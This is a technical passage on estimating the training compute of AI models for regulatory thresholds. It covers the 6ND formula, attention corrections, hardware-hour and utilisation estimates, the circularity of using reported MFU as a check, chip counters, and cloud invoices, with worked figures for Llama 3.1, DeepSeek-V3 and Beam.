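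An auditor without either log can count the tokens in the stored data and multiply by the number of passes. This only works with the developer's own tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens. Llama 3's tokeniser averages 3.94 characters per token on a sample of English, compared with 3.17 for Llama 2's, so counting Llama 3's English data with the older tokeniser would give about 24% too many tokens.

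A standard record would prevent many of these mistakes. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (Ding, Oh et al., 2026) describes a benchmark for AI infrastructure in which every submission includes a "workload card". It lists the number of parameters and layers, the batch size, the sequence length, the number of iterations recorded, and whether the model uses a mixture of experts. Those fields are nearly enough to calculate 6ND, though only for the recorded iterations, which may be a small sample of a long run. A regulator using such cards would have to require one for each stage of training, with totals for the whole stage.

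### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, generating a token takes about 2N operations and training on it about 6N. The developer may train the model on only some of the tokens it generates, so the formula needs both counts:

C ≈ 2 × N × G + 6 × N × R

G is the number of tokens the model generates, and R is the number it trains on, including repeats. Prompt tokens add to G because the model has to process them during generation, and they add to R if they are part of the training sequences. If the count includes another model that scores the answers or supplies a comparison, that model adds two operations per active parameter for each token it reads.

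Suppose a model with 100 billion parameters generates a trillion tokens and its developer trains it on the best 200 billion. Ignoring prompts, generation takes 2 × 10^23 FLOP and training takes 1.2 × 10^23, for a total of 3.2 × 10^23. An auditor who counted only the tokens used for training would get 1.2 × 10^23 and miss more than 60% of the stage's compute. Assuming instead that the developer trained on every generated token would give 8 × 10^23, which is 2.5 times the actual total.

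### Attention and the Commission's footnote

The largest omission from 6ND is part of attention, the calculation that relates each token to the ones before it. In this part, the computer scores how relevant each earlier token is and uses the scores to combine information from those tokens. These steps multiply numbers computed from the tokens by each other rather than by parameters, so 6ND, which counts only operations that use parameters, leaves them out.

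Both calculations show up in the operation formulas in *LIMINAL* (2025), a study of how fast hardware can run language models. With T for the context length (the number of tokens the model processes together) and d for the width, each takes 2 × T × d operations per token in each layer. Together they take 4 × T × d. But a language model looks only at earlier tokens, so an average token has about half the context to look back on. That halves the count to 2 × T × d. The backward pass again takes twice as much as the forward pass, so training takes 6 × T × d per layer and token. With L layers, the corrected formula is:

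C ≈ 6 × D × (N + L × T × d)

To see when the extra term matters, compare it with N. In the standard transformer that Kaplan and colleagues describe, the attention matrices in each layer have 4d² parameters and the feed-forward matrices have 8d². The layers therefore have N = 12 × L × d² parameters in total. Dividing the attention term by N gives:

(L × T × d) / (12 × L × d²) = T / (12 × d)

The number of layers cancels out, and the width remains. Kaplan and colleagues therefore ignore attention when the width is much larger than one twelfth of the context length.

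The Commission cites Kaplan and colleagues' paper for the 6ND formula but, in a footnote, gives a different condition for using it. It says 6ND applies to a dense model with many more *parameters* than a twelfth of its context length in tokens, because the context-dependent compute is then negligible. The derivation shows that Kaplan and colleagues' condition is right and the footnote's is wrong. Someone probably confused the model's width with its parameter count.

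Almost every model meets the Commission's condition. One twelfth of a 131,072-token context is about 10,900, and the smallest model in the Commission's list of examples has 600 million parameters. A model with a billion parameters would meet the condition until its context approached 12 billion tokens. The table below compares the condition with the operations that attention adds to two Llama 3 models, as a share of the operations that involve parameters.

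| Context length (tokens) | One twelfth of it | Added by attention, 405B model (width 16,384) | Added by attention, 8B model (width 4,096) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 683 | 4% | 14% |
| 131,072 | 10,923 | 67% | 229% |
| 1,048,576 | 87,381 | 536% | 1,832% |

Both models pass the Commission's test in every row. At 131,072 tokens, however, 6ND would account for less than a third of the 8B model's operations.

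Omitting attention can change how a model is classified. Suppose a developer trained a model shaped like Llama 3.1 405B on 3.5 trillion tokens, all in sequences of 131,072. The Commission's formula gives 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP, below the threshold for systemic risk. Including attention gives 1.4 × 10^25, above it. The lower figure probably wouldn't be acceptable under the footnote, since the error is larger than the Commission's 30% margin. But a provider that followed the footnote in good faith would have no reason to check for the error.

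Developers usually train on long sequences for only part of a run, which limits the error. If the rest of the training used 8,192-token sequences, about 42% of the 405B model's tokens would have to come in sequences of 131,072 tokens before attention pushed the total more than 30% above the result of the Commission's formula. For the 8B model, 12% would be enough. Erben and colleagues recommend a more detailed formula if training happens mainly on sequences above 100,000 tokens. That threshold is reasonable for a very wide model but too high for a narrow one like the 8B model, where attention takes as many operations as the parameters do at about 57,000 tokens.

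In mixture-of-experts models, attention can become important at shorter contexts than T / (12 × d) suggests, because using only a few experts per token reduces the number of active parameters but not the attention between tokens. The auditor should therefore compare L × T × d directly with N_active instead of relying on width alone.

### Llama 3.1 405B

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The simple formula gives:

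6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) = 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

This matches the training budget in Meta's report. Erben and colleagues compare it with a detailed figure of 4.06 × 10^25, which takes sequence length into account. They put about 5% of the training at 131,000 tokens per sequence and most of the rest at about 8,000. Using those shares and the dimensions that Meta published, the corrected formula reproduces their figure:

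| Operations | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Parameters, without the input table (403.7 billion) | 3.78 × 10^25 |
| Attention, 95% of tokens at a context length of 8,192 | 0.15 × 10^25 |
| Attention, 5% of tokens at a context length of 131,072 | 0.13 × 10^25 |
| Total | 4.06 × 10^25 |

The simple figure is about 6% lower than the detailed one. Nearly half of the attention operations come from the 5% of tokens in long sequences, so an auditor needs to know the sequence length at each stage, not just the longest context the model supports. An auditor who assumed that Meta had used sequences of 131,072 tokens throughout would calculate a total of 6.3 × 10^25 operations.

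Even the detailed figure depends on how the training software handles attention. Meta packed several documents into one sequence and prevented tokens in one document from attending to another. Tokens in short documents therefore had fewer earlier tokens to attend to than the calculation assumes, so the model probably required somewhat fewer than 4.06 × 10^25 operations. Software that calculates every score and then discards the unwanted ones would perform twice the attention operations shown in the table, for a total of 4.3 × 10^25. A count of the operations that the model's design requires should exclude those discarded scores.

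Other operations matter much less. For example, converting the attention scores into weights would add less than 0.2% to the forward pass at a context length of 8,192, even at ten operations per score.

Meta's report also contains a token count that is easy to use by mistake. Before the run, Meta calculated that the best use of the budget would be a model with 402 billion parameters trained on 16.55 trillion tokens. Using that forecast's token count for the 405B model would give 4.0 × 10^25 FLOP, about 6% more than using the actual token count. By coincidence, the higher result would look as if it had been correctly adjusted for attention.

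### How large the error is

The error in an operation count depends mostly on what the person doing it knows about D.

| Source of error | Full records | Weights but no token count | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | About 1% for a large dense model | About 1%, if the model stayed the same size | A factor of 2 or 3; more if the share of active parameters is unknown |
| Training tokens | A few per cent, mainly from repeated steps and blank tokens | A factor of 2 or more | A factor of 2 or 3, or more |
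| Attention, for a model like Llama 3.1 405B | A few per cent | Between 4% and 67% of the parameter operations, if contexts ranged from 8,192 to 131,072 tokens | The same, with the model's width also unknown |
| Reinforcement learning | Small, if the developer logged all generated tokens | Unknown | Unknown |
| Plausible overall error | About 5% | A factor of 2 to 3 | A factor of 3 to 30 |

The percentages follow from the examples in this section, while the factors for unknown inputs are rough judgements. With full records, a developer should be able to count the operations covered by its chosen rule to within about 5%. That is much better than the Commission's 30% margin and good enough to detect a run a third larger than a reviewer had approved. Erben and colleagues want developers to supply a formula for each stage, along with the architecture, token counts and sequence lengths behind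 it, so that a regulator can check the work.

More detail also creates more chances for arithmetic mistakes. In one of Epoch AI's worked examples, a layer that processes images takes about 10^12 operations per image, but the guide's own formula gives 1.6 × 10^8. The example has the dimensions of the image where those of the much smaller filter belong. Comparing a detailed count with a simpler one is an easy way to catch errors this large. Software that counts operations automatically is not a safe substitute, since it can miss some operations and count others twice.

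Someone who has the weights but no training records knows the parameter count N almost exactly but has very little evidence about the token count D. N doesn't determine D. Llama 3.1 405B trained on about 39 tokens per parameter, while two small models in the Commission's list trained on about 870 and 60,000. The second small model has less than a sixth as many parameters as the first, but it took more compute to train.

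The weights can still help narrow down the total. A dense model with 405 billion parameters reaches 10^25 FLOP after about 4.1 trillion tokens and 10^26 after about 41 trillion. An auditor may be able to establish from the developer's statements that it used well over 4.1 trillion tokens. But the auditor could not tell from the same evidence whether the number was 15 trillion or 20 trillion, and the higher number would mean a third more compute.

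An outsider who has neither the weights nor the token count must guess both the number of parameters and the number of tokens. If each guess could be wrong by a factor of three and the errors are independent, the compute estimate could be wrong by a factor of nearly five. If both guesses are wrong by a factor of three in the same direction, the estimate is wrong by a factor of nine. For a mixture-of-experts model, the outsider may know the total number of parameters from a press release but not how many are active.

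When almost nothing about a model is public, Epoch AI sometimes estimates its training compute from its test scores. It collects models with known training compute, fits a curve relating compute to score on each of many tests, and finds the compute that would match the unknown model's results. This works best when the models are about equally efficient at turning compute into capability. For leading models from 2024, Epoch AI used only comparison models at least about as efficient as the Llama 3 family. Distillation or unusually good data could make the estimate far too high. The method is also circular for a regulator that uses compute as a sign of capability, because it infers compute from capability.

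Epoch AI labels each entry in its database with a confidence level that corresponds to a 90% interval. "Confident" means within a factor of 3, "likely" within a factor of 10, and "speculative" within a factor of 31. Epoch AI gives GPT-4 as an example of a speculative estimate because it relies on second-hand reports of the hardware and training time. Even a "confident" estimate of 3 × 10^25 FLOP has an interval from 10^25 to 9 × 10^25 FLOP.

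## Estimating from accelerator-hours, peak speed and utilisation

An auditor who has no token count, or who wants to check one, can start from the hardware. A hardware estimate multiplies the time that the chips spent on a run by the speed they reached:

C = N × L × H × U

N is now the number of chips, not the number of parameters. L is the number of seconds the chips ran, H is each chip's peak speed in FLOP/s, and U is utilisation, the share of peak speed that the chips achieved. N × L is the accelerator time, which developers usually report in accelerator-hours. H × U is the speed each chip achieved, so an auditor with a direct record of that speed needs neither H nor U.

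The European Commission applies the formula to a language model whose developer reported 370,000 hours on H100 chips. It takes a peak of 989 TFLOP/s (1 TFLOP/s is 10^12 FLOP/s) and assumes a utilisation of 50%:

370,000 × 3,600 × (989 × 10^12) × 0.5 = 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP

The hours come from the developer and the peak speed from the chip's maker. The 50% utilisation is a guess, and any percentage error in it causes the same percentage error in the total.

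Erben and colleagues see an advantage in that the method works the same way for any training technique. If a model learns by searching through thousands of possible moves, the accelerator-hours already include the search, so nobody has to derive a formula for it. But the hours aren't broken down by purpose, so a developer whose counting rule excludes evaluations has to log them separately or run them on other chips. The method also misses work done on hardware the developer doesn't control, such as generating synthetic data that the developer buys from another company's model.

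### Accelerator-hours from job logs

Large clusters have a scheduler, a program that assigns chips to jobs and records when each job starts and ends. A job's accelerator-hours are its number of chips multiplied by its duration in hours, and the run's total is the sum over all its jobs.

If the number of chips changed during the run, each period needs its own term. Suppose a developer trained on 8,000 chips for 30 days and then on 16,000 for 60 days. The total is 1.2 million chip-days, or 28.8 million accelerator-hours. Using the final count of 16,000 chips for all 90 days would overestimate the total by 20%, and using the midpoint of 12,000 would underestimate it by 10%. If utilisation also differed between the periods, each term needs its own U.

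For clusters with several types of chip, the Commission suggests using an average peak speed, weighted by the number of chips of each type. This works if every type ran for the same time and reached the same share of its peak. Older and newer chips often differ in these respects, so a separate calculation for each type is safer.

A scheduler records how long a job held its chips, which is longer than the time the chips spent training. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes the difference in unusual detail. Reflection pre-trained Beam, an openly released mixture-of-experts model, on 6,144 NVIDIA GB300 chips over 21.9 days, but the cluster was doing other work for 1.7 of those days. The run also had to recover from an interruption 103 times. Half of the recoveries took more than 9.7 minutes to reach the first new training step, and the chips typically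 needed about another half hour to get back to 90% of their normal speed. In 19 cases, the run crashed again before it had regained full speed.

Reflection summarises these losses as "goodput", the share of the run's time spent on training steps that remained part of the final model. Goodput was 77% overall but rose to 92% for the last fifth of the steps, after engineers restarted the run with better fault detection and other fixes. An auditor therefore couldn't safely apply the overall average to one part of the run.

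The chip count, N, can be ambiguous too. Reflection used 64 of the 72 chips in each rack for the run and kept the other eight as spares, which ran less important jobs. At 64 per rack, the run's 6,144 chips occupied 96 racks, which hold 6,912 chips in total. Counting every installed chip would overstate N by 12.5%.

This idle time doesn't distort the estimate as long as L and U cover the same hours. An auditor can use all the hours a job held its chips, with utilisation averaged over those hours, including idle ones. The auditor can also use only the productive hours, with the higher utilisation the chips reached in them. The common mistake is to multiply all the hours by the higher utilisation.

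### Peak speed

Chip makers often list a peak speed for each number format that is double the one that applies to ordinary training. NVIDIA's H100 data sheet lists 1,979 TFLOP/s for 16-bit arithmetic, with an asterisk. The Tübingen ML Cloud, a computing service that runs H100s, explains in its documentation that the asterisked figures assume sparsity and are half as large without it.

Sparsity here means setting half of the parameters to zero so that the chip can skip them. The maker still counts the skipped operations in the chip's peak speed, which doubles the figure. Developers rarely train large models this way, so the undoubled figure is nearly always the right one. It is also right for a model trained with sparsity if the counting rule covers only the nonzero parameters.

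| Number format on the H100 (SXM version) | Peak without sparsity, TFLOP/s | Peak with sparsity, TFLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| TF32, a shortened 32-bit format | 495 | 989 |
| BF16 and FP16 (16-bit) | 989 | 1,979 |
| FP8 (8-bit) | 1,979 | 3,958 |

The same numbers appear in both columns, one row apart, so when a developer's document gives the H100's peak as 1,979 TFLOP/s, the figure may be for 8-bit training, or it may be the doubled 16-bit figure copied by mistake. An auditor therefore has to ask for the format as well as the number. The auditor also needs the chip version, because the H100 that plugs into a standard PCIe slot has a 16-bit peak of only about 756 TFLOP/s.

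Developers increasingly mix formats within one run, so that no single peak applies. Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, a study by engineers at NVIDIA, calculate an effective peak. They divide the operations done in each format by that format's peak, which gives the shortest time in which a chip could do them, and then divide all the operations by the sum of these times:

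H_eff = (F₁ + F₂ + …) / (F₁/H₁ + F₂/H₂ + …)

F₁ is the number of operations in the first format and H₁ is that format's peak speed. If half of an H100's operations were 8-bit and half 16-bit, the effective peak would be 1,319 TFLOP/s. A simple average of the two peaks would give 1,484 TFLOP/s, which is too high because the chip spends more of its time on the slower format.

When different models share a chip and use different formats, Erben and colleagues recommend a cruder rule, which is to use the peak speed of the smallest format. They accept that this may overestimate the total, which they consider the safer error for a regulator. The overestimate can reach a factor of two if the smallest format is 8-bit but nearly all the operations were 16-bit. The rule overestimates only if U stays the same. A developer that measured utilisation against the 16-bit peak must multiply by the 16-bit peak,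 even if the chips were doing 8-bit arithmetic, because otherwise H × U would not equal the speed the chips reached.

### DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek's published figures for its V3 model show how much these choices matter. According to DeepSeek (2024), V3 has 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The company used H800 chips, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with slower connections between chips but the same speed in the formats used for training. The whole project, excluding earlier research and experiments, took 2.788 million H800-hours.

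The operation count for pre-training is 6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) = 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Dividing by 2.788 million accelerator-hours gives 327 TFLOP/s per chip. This implies a model FLOP utilisation (MFU) of about 33% against the 16-bit peak and about 17% against the 8-bit peak.

The hours in that calculation include 119,000 spent extending the model's context length and 5,000 spent on post-training, but the tokens cover only pre-training. Using only the 2.664 million pre-training hours raises the achieved speed to 343 TFLOP/s and the 16-bit utilisation to 35%.

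Both peaks have a claim to be the right one. DeepSeek did most of the matrix multiplications in 8-bit arithmetic, but kept attention, the output table and a few other sensitive parts in 16 or 32 bits. The company itself measures utilisation against the 16-bit peak. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), a later paper from the company, gives an MFU of 43.7% or 38.9% for V3, depending on how one counts attention. Both figures describe the same training steps, at a rate of 273 billion tokens a day on 2,048 chips. The simple formula gives a third value for that rate:

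| Operations counted | Speed per chip, TFLOP/s | MFU against 16-bit peak | MFU against 8-bit peak | Pre-training total, FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six per active parameter and token | 343 | 35% | 17% | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| As DeepSeek counts them, with attention to earlier tokens only | 385 | 39% | 19% | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| As DeepSeek counts them, with attention between all tokens | 432 | 44% | 22% | 4.1 × 10^24 |

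The hardware, running time and number of tokens are the same in every row, but the MFU rises by a quarter from the first row to the last. The middle row is the best of the three because the model only needs attention to earlier tokens. Without a specified row and column, "DeepSeek's MFU" could mean anything from 17% to 44%.

An outsider who knew only the chips and the hours would have had to assume a utilisation. The usual assumption of 30–50%, with the 16-bit peak, gives 2.8 × 10^24 to 4.7 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training, a range that comfortably includes the first two rows. An outsider who also knew about the 8-bit training and used the 8-bit peak would get 5.7 × 10^24 to 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is further from the true figure despite the extra information. With the doubled 8-bit figure from the data sheet, even the low end is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which would put V3 above the EU's threshold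 for systemic risk.

The hours are also uncertain. DeepSeek says that each trillion tokens took 180,000 H800-hours, and multiplying that rate by 14.8 trillion tokens gives exactly 2,664,000, its figure for pre-training. The company may therefore have calculated the hours from the token count and a typical processing rate instead of adding up its job logs. If so, the hours leave out time lost to restarts and aren't independent evidence for the token count.

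### Four readings called utilisation

The Commission's guidelines define U as the "average percentage of GPU utilisation achieved". They don't specify which measurement of utilisation a provider should use, and engineers use the term for at least four different measurements.

| Reading | What it measures | What a hardware estimate gives with it |
|---|---|---|
| "GPU busy" percentage | The share of time in which the chip is running any program at all | A total that is far too high |
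| MFU | The operations in the model's formula, as a share of peak | The operation count again |
| Hardware FLOP utilisation | The same operations plus any recomputation | A total that includes recomputation |
| Overall FLOP utilisation (OFU) | The activity of the chip's matrix units, from its own counters | An independent total that includes recomputation and padding |

The busy percentage is the easiest to find, because standard monitoring tools display it as "GPU utilisation". A chip counts as busy even while it copies data or waits for a message from another chip, so the reading can stay near 100% while the chip does little arithmetic. A provider that took the Commission's wording literally and entered 95% for a run with an MFU of 35% would report about 2.7 times the correct total. Erben and colleagues also warn that when several programs share a chip, the reading doesn't show which of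 them was busy.

MFU and hardware FLOP utilisation differ only if the developer used recomputation. If the developer repeated the whole forward pass, an MFU of 30% would correspond to a hardware FLOP utilisation of 40%. The Commission's rule excludes recomputation, so MFU is the one to use. Pedersen and colleagues describe a video model trained on 256 chips with a reported MFU of 26%, while the chips' counters showed 34%. The developers had used recomputation, and adding it to the formula raised the 26% to 33%. The engineers treat the 26% as a mistake in the software's formula. The formula was wrong for measuring how much computation the chips performed, but an estimate of training compute for the Commission should use the 26%.

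### Why reported MFU confirms nothing

Erben and colleagues suggest checking an operation count against a hardware estimate, and list MFU among the records needed for that estimate. If the developer supplies the MFU, the check is circular.

Training software doesn't observe MFU. It calculates it from the model's formula, by dividing the operations that the model required by the operations that the chips could have done at peak speed in the same time. With P for the active parameters and D for the tokens, this is:

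MFU = (6 × P × D) / (N × L × H)

Using this as U in the hardware formula gives:

C = N × L × H × (6 × P × D) / (N × L × H) = 6 × P × D

The chips, the hours and the peak speed cancel, leaving the operation count. The two estimates will agree even if the developer counted only half the chips or used the doubled peak from the data sheet, as long as it used the same wrong numbers to calculate the MFU. They will also agree if the operation count is wrong.

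Beam shows how convincing the agreement can look. Reflection reports an average MFU of 18% over the training steps that it ran, measured against a peak of 2,250 TFLOP/s. Taking the 20.2 days when the cluster was working on Beam, and the 77% of that time which was productive, the hardware estimate is:

6,144 × (20.2 × 86,400) × 0.77 × (2,250 × 10^12) × 0.18 = 3.34 × 10^24 FLOP

Beam has 23.4 billion active parameters and trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, so the operation count is:

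6 × (23.4 × 10^9) × (23.8 × 10^12) = 3.34 × 10^24 FLOP

The two estimates agree to three figures. They had to agree, apart from rounding and any errors in the time records, because Reflection calculated its MFU from six operations per active parameter. The comparison is still a modest check on those records. Using 21.9 days instead of 20.2 would raise the hardware estimate by 8%, which suggests that the 77% does not count the days of other work as part of the run, although Reflection prints it beside the 21.9 days.

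An independent estimate needs a value of U that doesn't come from the run's own parameters and tokens. The best source is the counters built into the chips, described below. An auditor could also ask the developer to repeat a few training steps from a saved checkpoint under a profiler, a tool that records operations as the chip performs them. Profilers are accurate but slow training, so developers don't leave them on for a whole run. A short sample represents only the settings in use at that point.

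Stored traces can serve the same purpose after the run. Ding and colleagues collect traces that list every calculation on every chip with its start and end times, so that other people can work out new measures without repeating the experiment. An auditor would have to get the number of operations from the calculations in the trace, because deriving it from the parameter count on the accompanying workload card would make the estimate circular again.

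The remaining option is to borrow a utilisation figure from another run. This avoids the circularity but adds a large error, because utilisation depends heavily on software. Ding and colleagues found that one training framework, with the best settings they could find, ran up to three times slower than another on the same hardware and workload. Pedersen and colleagues describe a robotics model whose utilisation rose 2.5-fold when its developers removed a debugging option left switched on. An outsider could not have guessed the effect of that option from the chip type or model size.

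### Reading utilisation from the chip

Pedersen and colleagues built OFU to measure utilisation across NVIDIA's own clusters, where only about a fifth of the workloads reported an MFU at all. It relies on the fact that nearly all of a language model's arithmetic is matrix multiplication, which NVIDIA's chips do in special units called Tensor Cores. One counter records the share of clock cycles in which the Tensor Cores are working. The chip also reports its clock speed, which it lowers when it gets too hot or draws too much power. Multiplying the two gives the utilisation:

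OFU = (share of cycles with Tensor Cores active) × (clock speed / maximum clock speed)

Clock speed matters because manufacturers quote a chip's peak speed at its maximum clock. In one test of continuous matrix multiplication, an H100's clock averaged 1,352 MHz, while its Tensor Cores can run at up to 1,830 MHz. Even with the Tensor Cores active in every cycle, the chip would have reached only 74% of its peak speed. The rest of the H100 can run at 1,980 MHz, and using that figure instead of 1,830 MHz as the maximum would make OFU about 8% too low.

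The engineers first tested OFU on matrix multiplications, for which they could calculate the correct utilisation from the size of the matrices. They ran 3,500 multiplications of random sizes, each for five minutes, on two types of chip and in four number formats. The average error ranged from 0.6 to 3.5 percentage points depending on the chip and format, and OFU was usually too high, mainly because of padding. Chips process matrices in tiles of fixed size and fill incomplete tiles with zeros, so they do more operations than the task requires. The excess averages 2–3% for large matrices of convenient sizes but can exceed 50% for very small ones. After a correction for padding, OFU was within two percentage points of the calculated utilisation in at least 95% of the tests in every group.

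They then compared OFU with reported MFU for 608 real training jobs, which one research group had run on between 8 and 5,888 H100s. The correlation was 0.53 across all the jobs, and rose to 0.78 when the engineers excluded 82 jobs for which the training software had miscounted the operations.

The correlation of 0.78 shows how well OFU distinguishes efficient jobs from inefficient ones, but an estimate of total compute depends on the size of the error. A measure that was always double the true value would still have a correlation of 1. The size of the error varied with scale. Even without the 82 jobs, OFU and MFU differed by more than 10 percentage points in about one in six jobs. But in the groups of jobs with 768 or more chips, the average difference was between 0.3 and 4.1 points, which is 2–12% of the average MFU in those groups. In a separate month of training on 6,144 newer chips, the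 two measures differed by less than one point on average. Runs near a legal threshold use thousands of chips, so the results for large jobs are the most relevant, and they are well within the Commission's 30% margin.

The most useful result for an auditor comes from a 16-billion-parameter model trained on 288 chips. Its reported MFU of 54% made it look like one of the most efficient jobs on the cluster, but the counters measured 26%. The model shrank the data from a width of 2,048 to 512 before sending it to the experts, but the training software calculated the experts' operations using the original width. This inflated the operation count about threefold. A hardware estimate based on the reported MFU would have reproduced the inflated count and appeared to confirm it, while an estimate based on the counters would have exposed the error.

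The total from the counters would also have been too high. After the engineers corrected the formula, the MFU fell to 18%, so the counter-based estimate would have been almost 40% above the corrected operation count. Padding may explain part of the gap, because the experts' matrices were small. OFU is therefore more useful for detecting large errors than for resolving small differences, at least for models with unusual designs.

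Turning OFU into a total also requires knowing the number format. The counter shows how long the Tensor Cores were active, regardless of format, which is convenient for comparing jobs. But in each active cycle an H100 does twice as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit ones. An auditor therefore needs the right peak speed, which for a mixed-format run depends on how the operations were divided between formats. The developer would normally work out that division from the model's design, so the estimate is less independent.

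Finally, an auditor can't read the counters after the run. NVIDIA's monitoring software averages the activity counter over at most 30 seconds, so someone has to save a reading at least every 30 seconds during training. A reviewer who wants this evidence must ask for it before approving the run.

### The usual assumption and the Beam run

Outsiders rarely have a measurement of utilisation, so they assume a typical value. Epoch AI puts the typical range for large training runs at 30–50%, while Erben and colleagues give a wider range of 20–60% for language models. For example, OpenAI reported that training ImageGPT, an early image model, took about 2,500 days of chip time on NVIDIA's V100. Epoch AI assumed 16-bit arithmetic and 30% utilisation, and estimated that the run used 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

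Recent figures are often lower. Pedersen and colleagues found an average MFU of about 20% in a review of NVIDIA's internal clusters, and 25% across the 608 jobs. Those averages include small experiments that nobody had tuned. Beam is a better test of the assumption because it was a large, expensive run by a team that worked hard on efficiency. Its pre-training MFU was 21% when the run was going smoothly and 18% averaged over all steps, including the slow periods after restarts.

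The next table shows compute estimates for different values of U, using the full 21.9 days on 6,144 chips, which is probably all an outsider would know about the run.

| Utilisation | Estimate, FLOP | Compared with the operation count |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, top of the usual range | 1.3 × 10^25 | 3.9 times as high |
| 30%, bottom of the usual range | 7.8 × 10^24 | 2.3 times as high |
| 21%, steady MFU | 5.5 × 10^24 | 1.6 times as high |
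| 18%, average MFU over executed steps | 4.7 × 10^24 | 1.4 times as high |
| 12.8%, average over the whole period | 3.3 × 10^24 | The same |

An outsider who assumed 40% utilisation, the midpoint of the usual range, would estimate slightly more than 10^25 FLOP and conclude that pre-training alone had taken Beam over the EU's threshold. Counting the operations gives about a third of that. Epoch AI generally rates an estimate as "confident", meaning within a factor of three, when utilisation is the only assumption, but the error for Beam is slightly larger than that.

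The last rows of the table show that an estimate can be too high even when the MFU is correct. The 18% applies only while the model is training, but the 21.9 days also include time when the chips were restarting, repeating lost steps or working on something else. Utilisation over the whole period is 12.8%, which can't be calculated without the goodput figure.

Utilisation fell further when Reflection extended Beam's context length, to 13.7% on sequences of 32,000 tokens and 7.7% on sequences of 512,000. Part of the decline may come from Reflection's formula, which omits the context-dependent part of attention. That part was only about 2% of the total in pre-training but is a much larger share in long sequences, so the chips were probably doing considerably more arithmetic at 512,000 tokens than 7.7% implies. A hardware estimate that used the 7.7% figure would leave out the same operations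 as the simple formula.

The largest uncertainty about Beam's compute is in reinforcement learning, for which Reflection used about 10,500 chips over roughly four weeks. If all of them ran throughout, this stage took about 7 million accelerator-hours, more than twice as many as pre-training. Between 80% and 84% of the chips generated answers, and the rest trained the model on those answers. Reflection doesn't report utilisation for either group. It was probably low for the chips generating answers, since DeepSeek found that memory, not arithmetic, limits how fast its own model generates text.

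Each percentage point of utilisation in this stage, measured against the same 16-bit peak, adds about 5.7 × 10^23 FLOP. With identical job logs, pre-training and reinforcement learning together would total 6.2 × 10^24 FLOP if utilisation in this stage averaged 5%, and 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, above the EU's threshold, if it averaged 15%.

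## Checking against cloud invoices and chip inventories

A developer has bills for the chips it rents and purchase records for the chips it owns. These records don't give a total in FLOP, but they can supply the accelerator-hours for a hardware estimate or set an upper limit on them. They are also harder to falsify than the developer's own logs, because another company holds a copy. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, a study of how cloud companies could help regulators, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) consider it very difficult or impossible for a customer to alter the billing data.

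### From an invoice to FLOP

A cloud invoice typically lists the type of machine rented (the "instance type"), the hours, the price, and whether the customer rented the machine on demand or reserved it in advance. An auditor can use the instance type to look up the chip, its peak speed, and the number of chips in each machine. Machines built for training often hold eight chips, so an auditor who mistook their machine-hours for chip-hours would get an eighth of the correct total. The invoice doesn't show utilisation or the number format, so the auditor has to get these from the sources described in the previous section.

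Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, note that cloud companies already bill by chip-hour, which anyone can convert into a number of operations. If the auditor knows only how much money the developer spent, the calculation needs an extra step:

accelerator-hours = amount paid / price per accelerator-hour

C = accelerator-hours × 3,600 × H × U

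For example, the H100-hours needed for 10^25 FLOP at 40% of the 16-bit peak are:

10^25 / (3,600 × (989 × 10^12) × 0.4) = 7.0 million

Epoch AI uses a range of $1.50 to $3 per H100-hour for 2024, which puts the cost at about $10–21 million.

Prices have since become less predictable. 정 (2026) reported in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* that an H100 rented for $3.28 an hour on 7 September 2026, 22% more than a month earlier, because companies that couldn't get newer chips were renting old ones. In mid-October, an index of actual transactions was $2.74, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The cloud company Nebius raised its on-demand price from $3.85 to $4.50 on 1 October, according to 钛媒体's *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%*.

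The next table converts a payment of $20 million at several of these prices.

| Price per H100-hour | H100-hours | Training compute at 40% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| $1.50, the low end for 2024 | 13.3 million | 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP |
| $2.74, transactions in October 2026 | 7.3 million | 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP |
| $3.53, median advertised price in October 2026 | 5.7 million | 8.1 × 10^24 FLOP |
| $4.50, Nebius on demand from October 2026 | 4.4 million | 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP |

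The last three prices all applied in the same month, yet the compute estimates based on them fall on both sides of the EU's threshold. An auditor should therefore use the hours on the invoice when it lists them, and estimate compute from the amount billed only when no better data is available.

Erben and colleagues give a lower cost for 10^25 FLOP, about $7 million. They credit the figure to an earlier paper and don't show the calculation. At 40% utilisation it implies a price of $1 per H100-hour, well below the usual rental range. The figure may represent the cost of owning chips. In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (2024), Cottier, Rahman and colleagues found that estimates based on rental prices were on average about twice as high as those based on ownership. Halving $10–21 million gives roughly $5–11 million, which includes the $7 million.

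Faster training could also explain the figure of $7 million for 10^25 FLOP. At $2 an hour, $7 million pays for 3.5 million chip-hours, which is enough if the chips reached 40% of their 8-bit peak. Since the assumptions behind the figure are unknown, it is unsuitable for converting a real bill into compute. An auditor who applied it to a $15 million bill would get 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, but if the developer had paid $3 an hour and trained at 40% of the chips' 16-bit peak, the true total would be only about 7 × 10^24 FLOP.

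### Billed hours and used hours

Billed hours, even when counted correctly, can differ from the hours the run used. Cloud companies bill on-demand machines in units ranging from seconds to hours, and reserved machines for days or months at a time. The customer pays for a reservation whether or not the machines are busy. Suppose a developer reserves 10,000 H100s for 90 days and finishes training in 60. The bill covers 21.6 million GPU-hours, but the run used only 14.4 million, so an estimate from the bill would be 50% too high.

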